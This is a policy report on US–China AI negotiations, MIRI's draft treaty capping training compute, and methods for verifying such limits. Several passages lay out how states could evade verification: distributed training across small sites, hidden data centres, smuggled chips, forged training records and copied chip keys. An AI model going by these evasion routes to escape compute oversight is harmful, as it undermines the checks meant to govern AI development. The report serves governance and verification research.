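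China's policy of making more of its own chips dates from its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, so the controls did not start it. But they probably sped it up, and the reversals over the H20 gave Beijing a good reason to doubt that American supplies would last. When Washington licensed sales of the H200, Beijing restricted imports, which suggests that lifting the controls is not enough to make China buy American again. Beijing might have restricted imports even without the earlier bans, so it remains unclear how much of the policy was a reaction to them.

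BIS has also tried to limit the use of Chinese chips. In May 2025, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American rules, because their makers might have used American technology without permission. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington objects to China having advanced chips at all, not just to their sale to China. The official might then see a proposed ceiling on compute as another way to keep China from having them.

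China's public complaints are consistent with that suspicion but do not prove it. After the November rule was issued, the Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. On 1 December, it accused the United States of using the rule to "suppress China's artificial intelligence development" and to interfere with China's cooperation with other countries, as Global Times reported. The ministry was answering a question about an American advisory on the risks of doing business in China, and it mentioned the rule in a long list of grievances that included telecoms restrictions, sanctions on AI start-ups and limits on investment.

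The ministry objected mainly to unilateral measures. It did not discuss a limit that would apply to both countries, which China could consider without contradicting that objection. Still, after four years of such complaints, Beijing would find it awkward to accept a freeze that preserved the American lead, especially if the controls stayed in force. A ceiling that replaced the controls would be easier to defend at home, because Chinese negotiators could say they had got the restrictions lifted.

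Trump and Xi still met three days after the November rule's release and reached the understanding on military AI that Bessent described. The Commerce Ministry did not announce an end to the AI dialogue in its statement of 1 December. It is unknown whether the rule had anything to do with the silence about the session planned for 27 November.

The rule may also change what Bessent can offer China. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the administration. The Treasury's role suggests that Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, has more influence over chip controls than his public dispute with the commerce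 secretary had suggested. He could in principle offer to relax the rule in exchange for a ceiling on China's chips, but there is no public sign that he has.

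## Draft agreements that would cap computing power

Researchers without a mandate from any government have drafted agreements that would limit computing power in both the United States and China, whereas American export controls limit only China's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is more than fifty pages long.

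The MIRI draft has fifteen articles, most with notes and historical precedents. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's researchers think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. They concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, end the American technological lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Governments that consider the danger smaller would want a higher cap, but they would still need rules on most of the same subjects.

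### Three thresholds for training

| Threshold in FLOP | What it applies to | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Any training run | The developer needs approval beforehand |
| 10²³ | Further training of a finished model, including any model older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| 10²⁴ | Any training run | Prohibited |

Under the MIRI draft, training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. For larger runs, a developer would have to show its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the agency could stop the run if the model began to look dangerous. The agency could also allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, even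 above the highest threshold.

The draft counts either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. This would prevent a developer from counting an 8-bit operation as only half of a 16-bit one.

The draft agreement has another loophole, because its thresholds apply to each training run and it has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could train one model in a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP each and almost reach the highest threshold without asking for permission. The 1972 missile agreement had a similar gap, since it counted launchers but not the warheads on each missile.

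### How long a prohibited run would take

If an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, the time needed to reach the highest threshold is:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

| Size of run in FLOP | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
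| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 99 years | 19 months | 6 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 2,500 years | 40 years | 5 months |

The figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an estimate by Epoch AI. It is one of the largest published for any model and 500 times the highest threshold. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Smaller models would exceed the limit too. The MIRI draft puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

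The draft's estimate is that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, not five, because it assumes 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed. Owners would not have to register a group of chips that size or smaller. On the draft's assumptions, 16 chips could reach the lowest threshold in about a week and the middle one in 73 days, but the highest would take impractically long. Someone with 16 unregistered chips and a downloaded model could therefore complete a prohibited run in less than three months.

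An equal limit on training runs avoids part of the dispute over unequal stocks of chips. Under the MIRI draft, laboratories in both countries would have to stop training large models, however many chips they owned. But American companies would still have more chips for running existing models, and probably better models. China could object to this advantage much as it objects to a freeze on warheads.

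### Which chips would have to be registered

Each country would have 120 days to put every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into registered facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Under the MIRI draft, a country would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The draft would also count a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction.

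The draft measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), as American export controls do. Its limit of 16 H100s is about 253,000 TPP. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence only when Chinese customers can use more than 12 million TPP at a data centre, roughly 47 times the draft's limit.

Unlike TPP, the draft takes memory into account. If it counted only speed, an owner could keep 106 of Nvidia's H20 chips without registering them. But the draft also requires registration above 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Each H20 came with 96 gigabytes, so an owner could keep only 13 without registering them.

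None of this limits the total number of chips in a country, but the draft lets an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, cap the number of AI chips that factories produce each year. The agency would also monitor those factories, the most important of which are in Taiwan. MIRI's researchers suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That might solve the legal problem, but Taiwan would still have to open its most valuable industry to an agency that Beijing helped run.

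### Why a fixed ceiling loosens

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. A run at the ceiling therefore produces a more capable model each year:

equivalent of the ceiling after *t* years = 10²⁴ × (yearly gain in efficiency)ᵗ

If algorithms need only a third as much compute each year to get the same result, then after two years a developer at the ceiling can get results that would have taken nine times as much compute with the original algorithms.

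| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent of the ceiling after 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁷ |

The MIRI draft takes its figure of a threefold yearly gain from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range was five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 5.3 to 1.8 times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about four times a year.

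The lowest figure in the table comes from Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Their small-scale experiments accounted for less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5 times a year. They concluded that much of the remaining progress came from improvements that help large runs more than small ones. If so, a low ceiling might weaken more slowly than the usual estimates imply. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is still far larger than their experiments, so it isn't clear how well their figure applies to it.

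Progress can also come in sudden jumps that averages don't show. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could make a ceiling obsolete before negotiators met to lower it. The estimates also cover years when people did nearly all AI research, and progress could be faster if AI systems take over much of that work.

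The two governments could keep lowering the ceiling. If the yearly gain were threefold, they would have to cut the ceiling to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years, and the registration limit from 16 H100s to fewer than two. After three years, a single H100 would be over the registration limit. Ordinary home computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter. MIRI's researchers doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

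### Banning the research that loosens it

MIRI's researchers therefore propose restricting research as well. The restrictions in their draft cover research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips and better ways of making them. The Coalition Technical Body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

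The precedents for this are mixed. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule. The draft also cites American export controls on cryptography, which lasted until 1996 but failed to keep the RSA algorithm from spreading.

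MIRI's researchers think monitoring is possible because few people can do the work. They put the technical staff of the leading companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. Officials could interview these people and check where they worked. However, they concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop an entirely different kind of AI unnoticed.

Counting researchers also becomes less useful if AI can do their work. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. They wrote that governments would have to control a model's use as well as its training if it could substantially automate AI development. By September 2026, Amodei thought that companies were increasingly using AI systems to help build their successors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps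 to pace AI development*. If he is right, the draft may already need the stricter controls that MIRI's researchers hoped to avoid.

### Compute after training, and training in many places

The MIRI draft limits only computation that changes a model's internal values. A company could still let a finished model work on each question for much longer, which by Ord's rule of thumb can make up for a much smaller training run. MIRI's researchers deliberately allow this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict this use too, but the draft makes it optional.

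Developers could also try to get around the ceiling by spreading a run over many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 chips, which cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. The chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, or in 36 days if slow connections halved their speed. The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one group, wherever they are, so the owner would break the agreement.

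Someone would still have to find the sites. The draft estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and 1,600 chips would be less than 2 percent of even the lower figure. The limit on connections between sites and the ban on research into distributed training would both make the training run harder. But developers have already used distributed training for smaller models, and they would still know how to do it after a ban on research.

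### Who would punish a violation?

The Executive Council in the MIRI draft decides by consensus. As long as its only members are the two countries with the most AI to hide, either government could block a surprise inspection on its own territory or a ruling that it had cheated. Baruch, by contrast, wanted to abolish the veto over penalties in 1946.

A government that could not get the council's agreement could act alone. If it had credible evidence that another country was trying to build superintelligence, it could impose sanctions or visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft would let it sabotage or seize chips, or destroy them in a military strike. It would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The other signatories would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation.

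MIRI's researchers argue that governments would use force against such a threat anyway, and that saying so in advance would deter cheating. This might work against a small country, which the United States and China could also cut off from chips. The threat of force is much less credible between the two of them, because both have nuclear weapons and few governments would keep a promise to stay calm after an air strike on one of their data centres.

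Leaving would be difficult too, because a country would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. By contrast, the United States could leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences with six months' notice and without giving anything up. The MIRI rule would stop a country from building up under the agreement and then racing ahead, but it would make governments more reluctant to join.

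### How the two countries would begin

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes one way to reach the agreement in stages, which the researchers call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two presidents would start with a joint declaration on responsible AI. They would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Meanwhile, each government would track the AI chips in its own country and fund research into verification.

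The two governments would then set up secure channels between senior officials. Once a year, they would confidentially tell each other the location and capacity of their data centres, and they would give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to check them only after that. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the first of these steps, but neither government has announced an exchange of figures on data centres. Such an exchange would bring the talks much closer to a negotiation over compute, because negotiators need a starting figure to set a cap.

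The plan relies only partly on the stepping-stone hypothesis. MIRI expects the political will for an agreement to come from a crisis or near miss, public pressure, or leaders who understand the danger. In this account, the early talks prepare the methods and habits that governments would need once they were frightened enough to seek an agreement.

### A limit on new data centres

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. The blog post, written before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, argues that even a crude limit would cause a significant delay, because AI systems will need huge amounts of new capacity to improve themselves.

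| | MIRI draft | Limit on new data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Register large groups and monitor their use | Unaffected |
| Training on existing chips | Prohibited above 10²⁴ FLOP | Unlimited |
| AI research | Partly prohibited | Unlimited |
| Main thing to count | Operations and chips | Electrical capacity of new sites |
| Effect | Stops the training of larger models | Slows the growth of compute |

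A limit on growth would be easier for both governments to accept because neither would have to switch anything off. It could also reduce the American lead in relative terms. If each country added 15 units of compute to the earlier figures of 75 for the United States and 15 for China, the totals would rise to 90 and 30, and the United States would have three times as much compute as China instead of five times. China might prefer this to a freeze, provided that it could get the chips.

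But the limit would not prevent any particular training run. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, a gigawatt can power about 800,000 of them, ignoring cooling and networking. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 52 minutes. Companies could also replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt, so computing power would keep growing in existing buildings. The proposal would suit someone who wants a few more years to prepare, whereas MIRI's researchers want to prevent a system they think nobody can yet build safely.

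### Who has asked for a limit?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,224 signatories when Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quoted this request, its only one. It does not ask for a compute limit, and according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, it does not call for a stop or a pause either. The tools could include a way to count or limit compute, but the signatories did not commit themselves to that.

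The letter's caution may have helped it attract support, since a numerical ceiling would have forced the signatories to agree on how dangerous current models were. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language slightly vague and suggested that the signatories had regulation in mind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage.

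Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. The Indian Express describes three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their work.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with the rest of the world.

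None of these steps would cap chips or the size of training runs. A compute limit could serve the second step, but under Amodei's plan training could continue while companies took time to make their models safe and evaluators checked the results. He does support a one-sided limit on compute, through restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic has also argued that democracies should protect their lead in computing power. Beijing would therefore have good reason to see his slowdown as a proposal that China stay behind.

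Amodei and MIRI's researchers disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well, while MIRI's researchers think even five years might not be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation and argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good practice and moderate caution will be enough. The choice between careful development and a ban on large training runs depends heavily on who is right about how hard it is to make AI safe.

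Others want a full prohibition. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The letter did not specify a compute threshold. It had attracted more than 50,000 signatures by late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety.

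US Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on building new AI data centres, which would limit the growth of American compute without requiring anything from China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in the United States. But it also recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Those measures could later support a limit on compute, though the institute has not proposed one.

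*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an early October survey in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was too slow. This suggests there may be public support for slowing down, but it is little evidence of whether people would accept foreign inspectors or a ban on some research.

### The response from Washington and Beijing

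Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also gave the American lead as his reason for not wanting new guardrails. These objections are even stronger against the MIRI draft, which would deliberately give up that lead, but weaker against a limit on new data centres, which could leave the United States ahead for years.

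The Chinese response to Amodei was hostile too. The state newspaper Global Times described his proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to the same article. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei had combined his proposed slowdown with support for chip controls. But we can't infer from it how Beijing would respond to a ceiling that applied equally to American companies.

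China's foreign ministry has been less specific. On 16 November, spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared resource for humanity and opposed political or ideological divisions in developing and governing it, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). She urged governments to cooperate but did not mention a compute limit. Her statement is as consistent with a demand to lift the American chip controls as it is with an agreement that treats both countries equally.

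## How a compute limit could be checked, and what checking would reveal

Any government that signed one of these drafts would have to show that it had declared all its large groups of chips and used them only as the agreement allowed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early technical plan for this, modeled on nuclear inspections. Chips would log traces of their work, owners would keep records of each training run, and governments would track new chips from the factory. Later plans mostly build on these elements.

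Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list four things that inspectors would need to establish:

- The owner has described each declared computation truthfully.
- The computation, as described, complies with the rules.
- Nobody has run anything else in a known data centre.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre.

Someone who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that check. A ceiling on chips mainly requires inspectors to find and count hardware. A ceiling on training runs would also require them to learn what the hardware had been doing, which is far more intrusive.

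### Looking from outside

Satellite observation is the least intrusive way to check a compute limit because it needs no permission, as when satellites were used to observe missile silos in the 1970s. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how much harder it becomes to identify a site this way as the site gets smaller.

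| Size in H100-equivalents | Power in megawatts | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 | A few outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt boundary for detection comes from a test of one open-source program that classifies satellite images. The program detected every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but warn that a government determined to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or even, with difficulty, 100,000.

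How much this matters depends on the limit. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. They would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in two other proposals. Satellites could therefore do much of the checking for a high limit but very little for a low one.

Electricity records can help find data centres if the utility cooperates. A data centre uses a lot of power steadily, day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Someone would therefore have to visit a suspicious building to find out what was inside, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

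### Following the chips

Governments could instead keep a registry of every AI chip's serial number, owner and location, from manufacture to destruction. This is feasible for new chips because few companies make them. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that the leading chips need, so monitors could compare their deliveries with the number of finished chips.

Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. If those were all H100s at one site, they would draw about a gigawatt, which would be noticed. If they were spread over 100 sites, each site would be at the edge of what satellites can recognise. Tracing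 a chip to its owner also does not show where it is. Epoch has located just 15 percent of the world's chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

A registry would also have to include Chinese factories. If it covered only Nvidia's chips, it would miss the 600,000 chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a factory would have to stop production if monitors could not track it, which would be a large concession for Beijing. Chipmakers already have production and sales records, but a registry shared by rival governments is only a proposal.

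Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. But the test is too imprecise to distinguish a registered data centre from a warehouse down the road, and it can't locate a chip its owner has disconnected. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

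The test also fails if someone can copy the key, and hardware security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for protecting computations. Some AI chips already have features that could support a location check, but those features might not withstand a government with the chip in its own laboratory. China would also have to trust a feature that an American company had designed.

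*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established and invasive mainly during setup. Cameras can show that the racks are still there, but not what the chips inside them are doing.

### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

Inspectors in a data centre can check that a chip's serial number matches the registry and that nobody has tampered with the chip. They don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a forbidden run uses a fraction *q* of a country's registered chips and leaves a trace on each of them. If inspectors choose *n* chips at random, the chance that they miss all the guilty ones is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they need:

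*n* ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − *q*) ≈ 3 ÷ *q*

| Share of chips used in the forbidden run | Chips to examine for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

For a given share of chips used in a forbidden run, the number inspectors must sample hardly depends on the country's total. If 1 percent took part, inspectors would need about 300 samples whether the country had 100,000 chips or ten million. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors would need more samples to detect it. If the run used 10,000 chips, they would have to examine about 300 chips from a stock of one million, or 3,000 from a stock of ten million.

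The trace is the difficult part. In Shavit's plan, the chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model values in the chip's memory, at random times so that nobody could swap in harmless values just beforehand. At an average of one snapshot every ten days, a chip that worked for 30 days would have a 95 percent chance of holding at least one. To allow for chips without a snapshot, the sample would have to grow from 299 chips to 314.

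Shavit also considers cheaters who use fewer chips for longer. This would hardly help them, because inspectors would have more chances to catch them. A snapshot is incriminating only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit, so the guarantee covers runs of at least twice the permitted size.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within a month. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 people at 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The MIRI draft's limit is a tenth as high, so the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors, or 3,000 for a 95 percent chance.

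These figures look encouraging because they leave out the hardest problem, which is that random sampling works only on chips inspectors know about. If the forbidden run takes place in an undeclared building, inspectors could examine every registered chip in the country without detecting it.

### Finding out what the chips computed

A snapshot contains only a fragment of a model, so it is meaningless on its own. Shavit's plan therefore requires the developer to keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run, repeat them on computers they trust, and compare each result with the next saved copy. If the results match and the snapshots fit the same run, the transcript is probably genuine. Inspectors can then add up the operations the run used.

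Repeating an entire run would take as much computing power as the original, so inspectors would repeat only parts of it. Even when the records are honest, the repeated results may not match them exactly, because small differences between machines change the results slightly. Inspectors would therefore have to accept near matches, which could let some forged records pass. Baker and colleagues list better tests for forged records among the unsolved research problems.

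A genuine transcript also doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else. Power meters could help by showing how heavily the chips were used, so that inspectors could compare this with the work the owner declared, but the meters would have to be very accurate. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. A measurement error of 10 percent could hide about 10²⁴ FLOP, an entire run at the MIRI draft's limit, every month. The same error would matter much less for a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP.

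Devices that monitor network traffic could be more precise. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, and a device between them could record a random sample of what they send. Inspectors would check the sample for traffic inconsistent with the declared work. The best version would record all traffic between individual chips, but according to Baker and colleagues that would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in a data centre. It would also be useless for checking encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the key.

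*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using a device at the data centre's connection to the outside world to record all the data that enters or leaves the cluster. This would be simpler than attaching a device to every chip. Inspectors could later use the record to help check whether the declared work produced the recorded outputs. The method is not designed to find undeclared data centres.

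Staff could reveal some of what the devices miss, and many people work on a large model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues think governments could introduce interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers sooner than any other method, because these need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, especially in a country where a whistleblower risks prison.

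Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute. They thought this would be possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner, even under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful, but the two groups share an author, Miles Brundage, and draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about hidden sites, which better monitoring of declared data centres would not reveal.

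### Why states refuse inspections

Better devices will not produce a limit if governments refuse to let anyone install them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the other side gains a dangerous military advantage, and that these two conditions often conflict.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for delay, the first state will keep its promise if:

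[*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)] × *V* ≥ *s* × *G* − *c*

Here *s* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *V* is what the two sides save by having a deal, *G* is what the cheater gains once it is armed, and *c* is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected loss when the deal collapses, and the right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating.

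In an invented example, *s* is 10 percent, *V* is 20, *G* is 60 and *c* is 1, so cheating has an expected profit of 5. If satellites and spies have only a 5 percent chance of detecting it, the expected loss is 2.9, which is less than the profit, and the state cheats. Inspections that raise the chance of detection to 20 percent increase the expected loss to 5.6, so the deal holds. But if the inspectors also learn where the state's defences are weak, the watching state could gain more by attacking and would want a larger share of the benefits to stay in the deal. If that reduces *V*, the other state's reward for complying, from 20 to 15, the expected loss falls to 4.2 and the state cheats.

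A state with nothing to hide may still obstruct inspectors, as Iraq did. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. Limits on battleships were more successful because spies could check them without inspections.

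This explanation applies only when both sides would want a limit they could check. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the technical problem matters only once adversaries are open to a deal in principle. Coe and Vaynman attribute domestic opposition largely to the conflict between transparency and security, since hawks demand inspections that the other side cannot accept. But some hawks would oppose a limit even with perfect inspections, because they expect to win the race.

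### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

A data centre makes the conflict worse because it can serve a bank, a hospital and an army at the same time. Vaynman and Volpe point out that states want to restrict the military use of such technology without losing its civilian benefits. The more precisely an agreement limits only military use, the more inspectors have to learn about every user's work.

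| Method | What inspectors need to establish | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where the large data centres are | Little that a capable intelligence agency does not already know |
| Chip registry | How many chips each owner has | How dependent a country is on foreign or smuggled chips |
| Location checks | Where each chip is | Which sites matter most, if the checks cover military chips |
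| Visits by inspectors | Whether the chips match the registry and are intact | The layout and security of the building |
| Recomputed training records | How large the run was | The model, its data and the methods used to train it |
| Network monitoring | Whether the chips did any undeclared work | Customers' data, and perhaps a way to spy or sabotage |

The two governments would worry about different disclosures. American companies have more advanced models to protect, so the United States would probably resist anything that exposed training records. China might find the registry harder to accept, because it would show how far China's computing power fell short of America's and could expose smuggled chips to American prosecutors. China might therefore demand an amnesty before declaring those chips. A list of data centres would also give an enemy targets, but the United States and the Soviet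 Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where they kept nuclear weapons.

The main reply is that inspectors can have secret records tested without seeing them. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and software both sides have examined. A developer would send in its encrypted records, an agreed program would test them, and only the result would leave the data centre. In a version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side would control the computers, while the developer's side would control the room around them and everything that left it.

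A test that returns only yes or no reveals at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, contains 16 trillion bits. Even if every test revealed one useful bit, inspectors running a thousand tests a day would need about 44 million years to copy the model. They could learn smaller secrets much sooner, such as whether a developer had trained on military data, so both sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

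Some of this technology already exists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, to run safety tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. The parties in that pilot were cooperating, whereas a rival government would have far more time and money to look for a flaw and might have access to the factory that made the chips.

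Privacy-preserving tests could make records of training runs much easier to share, but they would not help with a suspicious building that a government says is an army warehouse. Inspectors would have to go inside, and the government might refuse even if the building contained only ammunition. A limit on training runs would require both tests and inspections. A limit on the number of chips would make most of the tests unnecessary, but it would still require inspections.

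### Work that officials could start without a limit

Without agreeing to a ceiling, officials could begin by defining how to count chips, including whether a half-built data centre belongs in the total. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares nuclear inspectors' tools with possible checks on AI. Engineers from both countries could go through such a list together to see which checks they could accept.

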